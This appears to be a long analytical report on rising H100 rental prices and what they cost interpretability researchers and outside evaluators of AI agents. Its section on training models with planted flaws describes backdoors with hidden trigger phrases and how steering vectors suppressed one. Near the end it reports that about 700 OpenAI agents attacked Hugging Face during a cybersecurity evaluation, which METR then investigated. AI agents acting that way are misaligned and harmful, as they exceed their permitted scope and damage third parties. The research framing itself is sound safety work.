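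These rules stop one faulty listing from moving the composite, but they can also hide a rise among the smaller sellers. Suppose a large cloud charges $7 and has half the weight, and smaller sellers charge $2 and share the other half. The average is $4.50. If the smaller sellers raise their price to $3 and the large cloud keeps its price the same, the average rises 11 per cent, to $5, although customers of the smaller sellers pay 50 per cent more.

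Advertised prices also differ from the prices of completed rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals at specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6 per cent in 30 days. The median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The index gives more weight to large rentals, whereas the median counts each listing equally. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly, so the 79-cent gap does not measure the discount that buyers obtain. Still, a research group that rents one machine through a website will usually pay the advertised price, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to its costs.

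Even the timing of the rise depends on the index. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's figures, describes a 10 per cent increase in H100 rents between December 2025 and January 2026 and very little movement in March. SemiAnalysis' contract price rose most in February and March. In June, a few weeks after Ornn's record, Silicon Data's head of research, Steve Hou, said that prices "continue to modestly move upwards", without dramatic swings.

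Some of the disagreement is due to errors. IntuitionLabs points out that several trackers put AWS's on-demand H100 at about $3.90 an hour, when AWS's own list price is $6.88. The safest way to measure the rise is to compare each series only with its own past. Comparing the composite for October 2025 ($2.84) with the completed-rental index for October 2026 ($2.74) would suggest that H100s had become cheaper, although neither source shows that.

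### Sold out at the listed price

Like AWS, other sellers sometimes run out of on-demand machines while their list prices stay the same. According to SemiAnalysis, sellers generally raise the rate only once they believe the machines will stay fully rented at the higher price. This could explain why on-demand H100s sold out in February 2026 but many list prices didn't rise until the autumn.

In early 2026 a buyer with money could still fail to find GPUs. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or slightly newer H200s, half of the providers it asked were sold out. Most providers said none of their chips of that generation would come off contract soon. Customers with on-demand machines kept them, and others had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Some renters divided their clusters and sublet the parts.

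Sellers also demanded better terms. They could ask for longer contracts and more money in advance, and choose start and end dates to suit their stock. Most large specialist clouds wanted customers to commit for at least a year and preferred two or three. SemiAnalysis' prices for contracts of three months or longer assume the customer pays a quarter in advance.

Such terms can exclude a small buyer even when the hourly rate is low. Suppose a research group wants eight H100s for one month, or 5,840 GPU-hours. At Lambda's on-demand rate of $3.99, the month costs about $23,300. If the group can find only a one-year contract, it must buy 70,080 GPU-hours. At $2.35 each, these cost about $165,000, with $41,000 due at the start. The hourly rate is 41 per cent lower, but a group with $30,000 for the year cannot make the upfront payment.

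Annual budgets make this worse. A research group can't reserve GPUs in January if its grant starts in April, or commit to renting them the following spring if its grant ends in December. A company can reserve early, take more than it needs and sublet the rest. A grant-funded group also can't ask for more money when prices rise mid-year, so it gets fewer hours. A $30,000 budget that would have bought about 10,000 GPU-hours from Lambda at $2.99 an hour buys about 7,500 at $3.99.

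### Lab revenue, memory and other causes

Events in the first quarter of 2026 are consistent with the idea that AI labs' revenue drives GPU rental prices. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales rate projected over a year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Between December and March, the midpoint price for one-year H100 contracts rose 36 per cent.

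Prices and revenue match much less closely in other periods. Contract prices fell by 43 per cent between late 2023 and October 2025, even though the leading labs' revenue was growing fast. New chips evidently arrived faster than demand grew. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, but H100 rents barely moved. The contract midpoint for April was 5 cents above March, and Ornn's price ended May below its record. Ornn's price then jumped by 22 per cent in a single month of the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed.

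GPU rents could move before AI revenue if labs reserve GPUs in advance, or after it if list prices respond late. Both are plausible, so almost any pattern would fit a link between the two, and a single year of data can't show whether revenue drives rents.

Spending by AI users is another reason for doubt. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that usage had surged but spending on AI had slowed sharply because tokens had become cheaper. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies that use AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If compute rents simply followed what customers pay the labs, they should have eased too.

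Besides the labs, SemiAnalysis names open-weight models such as Kimi, and image and video generators, as sources of new demand. Labs and start-ups had also raised large sums from investors, which they can spend on GPUs before they earn anything. According to 정, demand for the H100 also came from companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newest chips. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, an article by a lender to GPU owners, explains that Nvidia had promised its Blackwell production to the largest clouds through mid-2026.

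The rising price of memory is the strongest rival explanation for higher compute prices on the supply side. AI servers need a lot of memory, and SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* later put the price of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, at ten times what it was a year earlier.

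Expensive memory does not raise the cost of running an H100 installed in 2023, which already has its memory, but it does make new servers more expensive. When that delays new data centres, customers compete harder for the old machines. Cloud companies can also pass memory prices on to customers directly. When Nebius raised its H100 rate by 17 per cent, it raised its separate charge for memory by about 41 per cent, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

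Memory is only partly a separate cause from AI demand, however. SemiAnalysis lists memory, optical fibre and gas turbines among the products that AI demand has made scarce. Higher lab revenue can therefore raise GPU rents by raising the price of memory, even if no lab bids for the GPU a researcher wants.

Borrowing has also become more expensive for some GPU clouds. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that CoreWeave pays about 7 per cent on most of its debt, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 per cent. Repaying a five-year loan for a $30,000 GPU takes about $7,300 a year at 7 per cent, or 84 cents for each hour of the year, and about $8,900 a year at 15 per cent, or $1.02 an hour. More expensive borrowing may keep rents up in 2027 if it stops companies from building, but bond buyers' worries in the autumn of 2026 cannot explain a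 rise in rents the previous winter.

The evidence suggests that compute rental prices rose because demand from many users of AI grew faster than the supply of chips, memory and servers. Lab revenue probably drove an important part of that demand in early 2026, but nobody has isolated how much it contributed to the price increase.

### When cheaper results cancel a dearer GPU-hour

Researchers ultimately pay for results, and the cost of a result is the price of a GPU-hour multiplied by the number of GPU-hours it takes. That number has been falling quickly for many tasks. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents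 less than 18 months later.

This is the main argument against worrying about GPU rents. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the time needed to make up for a rent increase by a factor *g* is

*t = log g / log 13 years*.

A 38 per cent rise takes about six and a half weeks to make up, a doubling about 14 weeks, and a tenfold rise about 11 months. The actual times are probably shorter, because Epoch AI's cost estimate is in dollars and should already include any amount that higher GPU rents added to the price of AI services.

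Part of the fall in token prices may not continue. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, but a price war lowers margins, which can't fall for ever. Cutting a margin from 80 per cent to zero would make tokens five times cheaper, but only once. For prices to fall 13-fold every year, models, software and chips must also improve.

The fall helps most when any model above a certain standard will do, for example to sort 100,000 transcripts, grade answers or write test questions. A research group may be able to save money on such work now by using an open-weight model. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared 11 open-weight models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar ability. Ornn estimates that running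 such a model on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens written if the GPUs are always busy. A group that leaves them idle half the time pays twice that.

Other research gains much less. Three projects that each cost $10,000 at the start show the difference.

| Project | What changes | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transcripts with any model above a set score | Cost per result falls 13-fold in a year | about $770 |
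| Test the newest model | Tokens cost a fifth less, but each task takes twice as many | $16,000 |
| Train on a fixed number of H100-hours | One-year contract rises from $1.70 to $2.35 | about $13,800 |

The figures for the newest model are illustrative and assume a price cut the size of Fable 5.2's. Someone evaluating the newest model can't switch to a cheaper one, so longer tasks can raise their bill even as the price per token falls.

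In the third project, the researcher pays the full increase in GPU rent. Someone who studies the inside of a particular open-weight model has to run that model, and a better model from another company doesn't make the old one any faster. More efficient software can reduce the GPU time for the same experiment, but the estimated 13-fold fall isn't evidence that it will, since most of that fall could come from switching models.

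A newer chip may help, but it also costs more per hour. In September 2026 Ornn's hourly price was $3.28 for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Moving an experiment from an H100 to a B200 would lower the bill only if the experiment ran more than twice as fast.

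## What does interpretability and alignment research cost in GPU time?

Recent interpretability papers on small open-weight models report using roughly 100 to 1,200 GPU-hours, which would cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars at the on-demand rates of autumn 2026. The largest open-weight models are much more expensive to study, because renting enough GPUs to hold one can cost more than $45,000 a month. Most of that difference comes from model size, and little of it from the price rises since late 2025.

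### Why buying tokens doesn't help

Interpretability researchers need to record or change a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, while the model runs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't allow either, as *The Fabric* from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) points out. NDIF is a service that gives researchers access to the internals of open-weight models.

Buying tokens from an open-weight model doesn't give researchers its activations either. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, charges $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, so sending it 3 billion tokens would cost $9,000. To see the activations, a researcher has to run the model on GPUs they control or use a service such as NDIF.

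### Reading and changing activations

Some experiments need very little computing. To build a probe, a researcher records a model's activations on, say, true and false statements and trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart. To steer a model, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer and checks how the answers change. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two studies that moved steering vectors between small models for less than $80 of GPU time.

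Activation patching takes more runs. The researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. Each copy tests one part of the model. A model with 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between words) in each of 32 layers has 1,024 heads, so testing every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts takes about a million runs. Faster approximations exist, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the reliability of such methods on the largest models as an open question.

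### Training sparse autoencoders

A single activation usually mixes many concepts. An SAE tries to separate them by rebuilding the activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. In the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use, the network turns an activation *x* into a list of features and then back into an approximation *x̂*. Training minimises

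*‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)*.

The first term penalises approximation errors, the second penalises using many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature to work out what it represents.

Testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can take more GPU time than training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 16 SAEs on language-model activations in about 84 H100-hours. Testing them took another 500 to 650 H100-hours, because the paper ran six evaluations on each of 244 saved versions.

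Training SAEs on larger models takes longer and needs more memory. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training 30 SAEs on two A800s took 17 hours for a model with 2 billion weights and 60 hours for one with 9 billion. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Peak memory rose from 20 gigabytes for the smaller model to 70 for the larger, too much for the 24-gigabyte workstation cards that some laboratories use.

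On a model with a trillion weights, good engineering can save far more than a lower hourly rate. Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model of that size, to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a small model, but that the one for Kimi needed 3 billion. Goodfire adapted software built for serving models to customers until each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second. Ten machines finished in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours. A simpler program would have taken nearly a week on the same machines, or about 13,000 GPU-hours. The 480 GPU-hours covered one layer of the model and did not include training the SAE.

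Google DeepMind has used far more computing on SAEs that anyone can download. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for the company's Gemma 2 models, which took over 20 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, would need about 44,000 hours to do a fifth of that. Google DeepMind (2024) also puts the project at about 15 per cent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion weights.

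Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first release.

### Tracing circuits

A circuit is the chain of parts inside a model that leads from a prompt to an answer. To trace one, researchers often train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a layer's calculation. Researchers can then work out how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature from one layer can contribute to every later layer, so the same concept doesn't have to appear repeatedly in the explanation, but the number of links grows with the square of the number of layers.

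In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights in 16 layers. Each activation is 2,048 numbers long, so the links between the 120 pairs of different layers need about 16 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model has. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, but the researchers compressed them to about 4. Even Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models, as McDougall and colleagues report.

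A whole paper requires many such runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a total of 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200s, excluding exploratory runs that produced no reported results.

### Training models with planted flaws

Alignment researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a back door, so that a hidden trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a method detects or removes the flaw. They usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

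Planting a simple flaw in a model can take little GPU time. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 20 minutes.

More thorough training costs much more. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that safety fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights takes 700 GPU-hours, and training one from scratch takes 5,700. They price training from scratch at $70,053, using an AWS rate of $12.29 per GPU-hour. At Lambda's rate of $3.99, it would cost about $22,700.

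For large models, memory is a bigger obstacle than time. Common training methods need about 16 bytes for every weight they adjust, compared with one or two bytes per weight for running the model. Training a model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 128 gigabytes, or two H100s, and training one with a trillion needs 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 H100s. Researchers can avoid most of this memory use with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

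### What higher prices add to a project

The table prices the projects above at Lambda's on-demand H100 rates for 2025 ($2.99) and October 2026 ($3.99), although some of the researchers used other chips.

| Project | GPU-hours | At $2.99 | At $3.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 1 billion weights | 136 | $407 | $543 |
| Activations from one layer, 1 trillion weights | 480 | $1,435 | $1,915 |
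| Train and test 16 SAEs | 584–734 | $1,746–2,195 | $2,330–2,929 |
| Safety fine-tuning, 8 billion weights | 700 | $2,093 | $2,793 |
| Full paper on transcoders | 1,000–1,200 | $2,990–3,588 | $3,990–4,788 |
| Train a model from scratch, 8 billion weights | 5,700 | $17,043 | $22,743 |
| First Gemma Scope (rough estimate) | 44,000 | $132,000 | $176,000 |

For most of these projects, the increase is between about $100 and $1,200. A doctoral student with a small grant would notice that, but it is unlikely to stop a funded project. The true costs are probably higher, because published totals often leave out failed and exploratory runs. If those runs used three times as much GPU time as the reported ones, the transcoder paper would cost up to $19,200 at the new rate, $4,800 more than at the old one.

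### A month with a trillion-weight model

Researchers need much more GPU time when they have to keep a large model running. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 cards, and because H100s usually come in machines of eight, researchers have to rent 16. Over 30 days, that is 16 × 24 × 30 = 11,520 GPU-hours. A model with 7 to 9 billion weights takes up at most 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so one GPU is enough.

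| Model | H100s | GPU-hours in 30 days | At $1.70 | At $2.35 | At $3.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 billion weights | 1 | 720 | $1,200 | $1,700 | $2,900 |
| 1 trillion weights | 16 | 11,520 | $19,600 | $27,100 | $46,000 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 32 | 23,040 | $39,200 | $54,100 | $91,900 |

The first two prices are the one-year contract rates of October 2025 and March 2026. The increase between them adds about $470 a month for the small model and $7,500 for the trillion-weight model. Someone who wants the GPUs for only a month can't get either rate. Lambda charges $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour for linked clusters, so 16 H100s would cost about $64,000 to $71,000 a month.

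Sixteen H100s are also close to the minimum for running a trillion-weight Kimi model on long texts. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists the smallest set-up for this as 16 H200s or H20s, both of which have more memory than an H100.

The leading open-weight models now have more than a trillion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, is a further-trained version of K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Its weights became available for download in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, have 1.6 trillion each, according to Shepparton News.

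Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in four bits each, but the files still take up 1,561 gigabytes. The official instructions call for at least eight B300s or 16 B200s, which are newer Nvidia chips. But Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on 16 H200s.

Larger models have raised research costs more than higher GPU rents have. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s for the four-bit version of that trillion-weight model. K3 needs twice as many H200s, so a researcher who moves to it from K2.6 pays double per hour even if rents stay the same. By comparison, most of the recent increases in H100 rents were below 40 per cent.

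Few experiments need a model for a whole month. Goodfire used its 80 GPUs for six hours. But a researcher who works interactively also pays for the GPUs while reading results and fixing mistakes. Sixteen H100s at $3.99 an hour each cost about $64 an hour, even when idle.

### Smaller models, older chips and shared features

Researchers who can't afford a large model usually study a smaller one. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed the machine-learning literature and found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. They built NDIF to close that gap, so they have a stake in that finding. But *Not All Attention Is Equal* also describes much of the detailed work as covering small and mid-sized models.

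Cost is only part of the reason, because large models are also harder to understand in ways that cheaper GPUs would not fix. They have many more parts that can interact, each answer may depend on more of those parts, and researchers suspect that large models pack more concepts into the same activations.

Small models also run on older chips. At the rates AWS charged before October 2026, a job cost less on an A100 than on an H100 unless the A100 took more than 3.5 times as long.

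Researchers can avoid the cost of training SAEs by using someone else's. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists SAEs and transcoders for many open-weight models, including one with 70 billion weights. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced free SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Researchers still have to run the model to use these tools in new experiments, and they can study only models for which someone has already trained SAEs or transcoders. Gemma Scope 2, for example, covers models with up to 27 billion weights.

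### Do findings on small models carry over to large ones?

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that findings from small models carry over to larger ones, and propose requiring labs to release a small "analog" of every frontier model, with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights. In one study they cite, researchers planted a back door in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and found a steering vector that suppressed it. They then used a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The share of triggers that worked fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. In another study, researchers transferred steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

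These results are encouraging, but they cover only a small part of the range of model sizes. The back-door study covered a sixfold difference in size, whereas Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as an 8-billion-weight model. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the method to work at 70 or 700 billion weights, but the steering experiments they cite used smaller models. Narmeen Oozeer, one of Upadhyay's co-authors, also led the back-door study, so their argument is not independent of part of its evidence.

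Trott (2025) is more cautious, finding in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for when a result in one model applies to another. Trott studied attention heads that look back at the previous word, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, trained from different random seeds. The heads developed in very similar ways, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A researcher might therefore expect to find the same mechanism in another model, but not necessarily in the same place.

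Size may also matter less than design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models. In models whose attention heads share some of their calculations, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and easy to disable, while in models of similar size whose heads work separately, they were spread out and harder to disable. A small model could therefore be a better guide to a large model of the same design than a medium-sized model of a different design. Kimi K3 uses two other kinds of attention, so neither group is an obvious guide to it.

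Training may matter too. Goodfire found that DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason at length before answering, was "qualitatively different" internally from models that had not, and had to find new ways to steer it. R1 is far larger than most models researchers study, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

Small models seem good enough for developing methods, but researchers still have to run a large model to show that a method works on it or that it has a particular flaw.

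### The National Deep Inference Fabric

NDIF reduces the cost of studying a large model by letting many researchers share one running copy. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free software library, and tests it locally on a small model. The same code can then run on NDIF's machines, where the researcher can read or change any activation in the large model. A task may take only a fraction of a second, so other people can use the model while the researcher thinks about the results.

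Northeastern University develops NDIF and runs it on Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the project also uses the National AI Research Resource and a second Illinois machine, DeltaAI. Access is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator.

The service is small, with 32 GPUs listed. One machine has eight H200s, and six others have four A40s each. At Ornn's September price of $4.56 per GPU-hour, renting eight H200s would cost about $26,000 a month. NDIF marks two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, as "hot", which presumably means they are loaded and ready. It marks Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", so users may have to wait for those to load.

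NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight. NNsight also runs on researchers' own hardware, so probably not all of these papers needed the shared GPUs.

The strongest open-weight models are too big for NDIF's largest machine. Its eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1,561 gigabytes. Large data-collection jobs would also keep other users off the machine. At the speed Goodfire reached, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would occupy all eight H200s for 60 hours.

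Researchers without an American affiliation or collaborator can still run NNsight on their own GPUs. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service of the same kind.

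## Can outside evaluators afford to test the strongest models?

A large nonprofit such as METR can afford to test the strongest models, but many university groups can't. One full run of a demanding agent test costs nearly $10,000, and a careful comparison of several models can cost hundreds of thousands. Evaluators usually spend most of that money on tokens and much less on renting GPUs. They also need the labs' permission to test unreleased models.

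### Why agents cost more to test than chatbots

In an older kind of test, a model reads each question once and writes one answer. An agent takes many steps, and at each one the model normally reads the whole history of the task again, so the cost grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, a task of *n* steps requires the model to read

*2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens*.

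Ten steps take 110,000 tokens, and a hundred steps take 10.1 million. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so reading costs 88 cents for ten steps and about $81 for a hundred. Real bills are often lower, because labs discount text a model has recently read and some agents shorten their history as they go.

The cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it in a loop. The EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison that cost $22,000 to run and found that the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks.

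Evaluators also need to repeat their tests, because agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, EvalEval reports that success can drop from 60 per cent in a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to succeed all eight times in eight runs. If the agent had the same 60 per cent chance of success on every task, it would pass fewer than 2 per cent of them all eight times. It must therefore be dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and a single run can't show which.

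Rare behaviour takes even more runs to find. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator needs *n* runs, where

*1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95*, so *n* is about 3,000.

Three thousand runs cost $6,000 at $2 each, but $1.2 million at $400 each. One attempt to reproduce a research paper can cost $400.

### What a full test costs

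The best public record of testing costs comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project at several universities. The project ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

Repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times on all nine models would cost about $320,000, according to EvalEval. An evaluator with one new model to test would need about a ninth of that, or $36,000. Many agents cost less to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 in API fees to put one agent through eight of the leaderboard's tests. But costs vary widely. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, one run cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

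*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* gives a total of $46,000 for 242 agent evaluations, which it took from the same leaderboard as the $40,000 total after the leaderboard's records had grown. EvalEval mistakenly treats the $46,000 as an independent reproduction of the earlier total.

PaperBench, a test built by OpenAI, costs much more per agent. The agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and another model grades the result against 8,316 criteria. EvalEval estimates that one evaluation costs about $9,500. Evaluating one agent eight times would cost more than $75,000, and comparing six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. Because many groups can't afford the full test, OpenAI also offers a version that checks the code without running it, which costs about $4,200 to run.

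These prices leave gaps in what researchers know. By autumn 2026 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and test are missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

### Token fees or GPU rent?

Tokens account for nearly the whole cost of running PaperBench. The agent in EvalEval's example used o1, an older OpenAI model, at $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading added $1,320. Each paper also needed 12 hours on an A10, a small Nvidia GPU. At $1.50 an hour, the GPUs cost $360, less than 4 per cent of the total.

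GPU rent matters more when a test involves training models. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 data-science competitions and has a GPU for 24 hours in each. The Well tests neural networks for physics and other sciences rather than AI agents. It requires the evaluator to train a network 80 times but not to buy any tokens.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if GPU rents doubled and labs passed on only their added cost. At a margin of 80 per cent, this would raise token prices by 20 per cent.

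| Test | GPU rent | Token fees | GPU share of bill | Increase if rents double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, one agent | $360 | $9,320 | 4% | 23% |
| MLE-Bench, one agent | $2,700 | about $2,800 | 49% | 59% |
| The Well, one network design | $2,400 | none | 100% | 100% |

METR's RE-Bench also has a large GPU bill. It tests whether agents can do the work of AI research engineers, using seven tasks that each last up to eight hours and need one to six H100s. One pass through all seven takes 56 to 336 H100-hours. That would have cost about $95 to $570 at the October 2025 one-year contract price of $1.70 per H100-hour, and it costs about $220 to $1,340 at Lambda's October 2026 on-demand price of $3.99. Much of that difference is due to on-demand rental being more expensive than a one-year contract. Eight passes at the higher price would cost about $1,800 to $10,700, plus the cost of the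 agent's tokens.

Cheaper models don't reduce this GPU bill, because the test gives every agent the same machines for the same length of time. The same is true of machine rental in MLE-Bench. A rise in GPU prices therefore adds directly to an evaluator's costs for both tests.

For most other agent tests, the evaluator buys tokens, and tokens for Anthropic's best models became cheaper in 2026 even as GPU rental prices rose. The claim that higher compute prices squeeze out safety research is therefore weaker for evaluators of closed models than for interpretability researchers, who have to rent GPUs themselves.

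### Testing this year's models

Most of these costs are for models released in 2025 or earlier. One of the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Fable 5.2 costs 47 per cent less for both, so a test that cost $1,000 on Opus 4.1 would cost about $533 if it used the same number of tokens. The test would cost more on Fable 5.2 only if it used at least 1.9 times as many.

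New models may well need that many tokens to show what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models larger token budgets on some of its private cybersecurity tasks. Success rates rose substantially for both older and newer models, but the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who gives a new model last year's token budget could therefore miss some of its abilities.

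The largest published bill for work on mid-2026 models is for an investigation, not a standard test. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the three used about $400,000 of API credits, ten times the original cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

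The investigators had to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their bill suggests that studying what agents did can cost far more than running them on an ordinary test, though it is not the price of testing one new model.

OpenAI gave METR those credits for free. METR could probably have paid for them, though few university groups could. $400,000 is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

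Even with this funding, METR lacks other resources. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. The statement lists building tests, keeping up with new abilities, checking developers' safety claims and carrying out assessments for companies and governments. Most of this work needs skilled people as well as compute. Difficult measurements add to that need, and METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

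Some new tests are expensive for reasons unrelated to compute. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To do it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy details of undisclosed software flaws, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, as much as five to ten full PaperBench evaluations.

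### Cheaper ways to test

Evaluators can run fixed-question tests far more cheaply by asking fewer of the questions. EvalEval cites research that cut the computing needed to run HELM, a large set of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project cut a general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2 per cent. This works because models give similar answers to most questions and differ on a small number.

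For agents, the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which would reduce a $40,000 comparison to between $11,400 and $20,000. The method keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier attempts have passed, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. The remaining tasks still require long runs, and their results still vary from run to run. When a test requires training new models, EvalEval found no general way to shorten it without changing what it measures.

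These savings are less useful for safety testing than they appear, because researchers designed the methods to preserve model rankings. A safety evaluator may care less about which model is best than about whether any model can do something dangerous. The shortened test would leave out a task that every earlier model failed, but a first success on that task could be the most important result.

Sharing results would save money too. EvalEval notes that a lab, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. Most publish only a final score, so others can't reuse the detailed results. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. EvalEval runs a project that converts results into a common format. But a shared archive can't replace the first test of a new model, and labs may not let evaluators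 share results from unreleased models.

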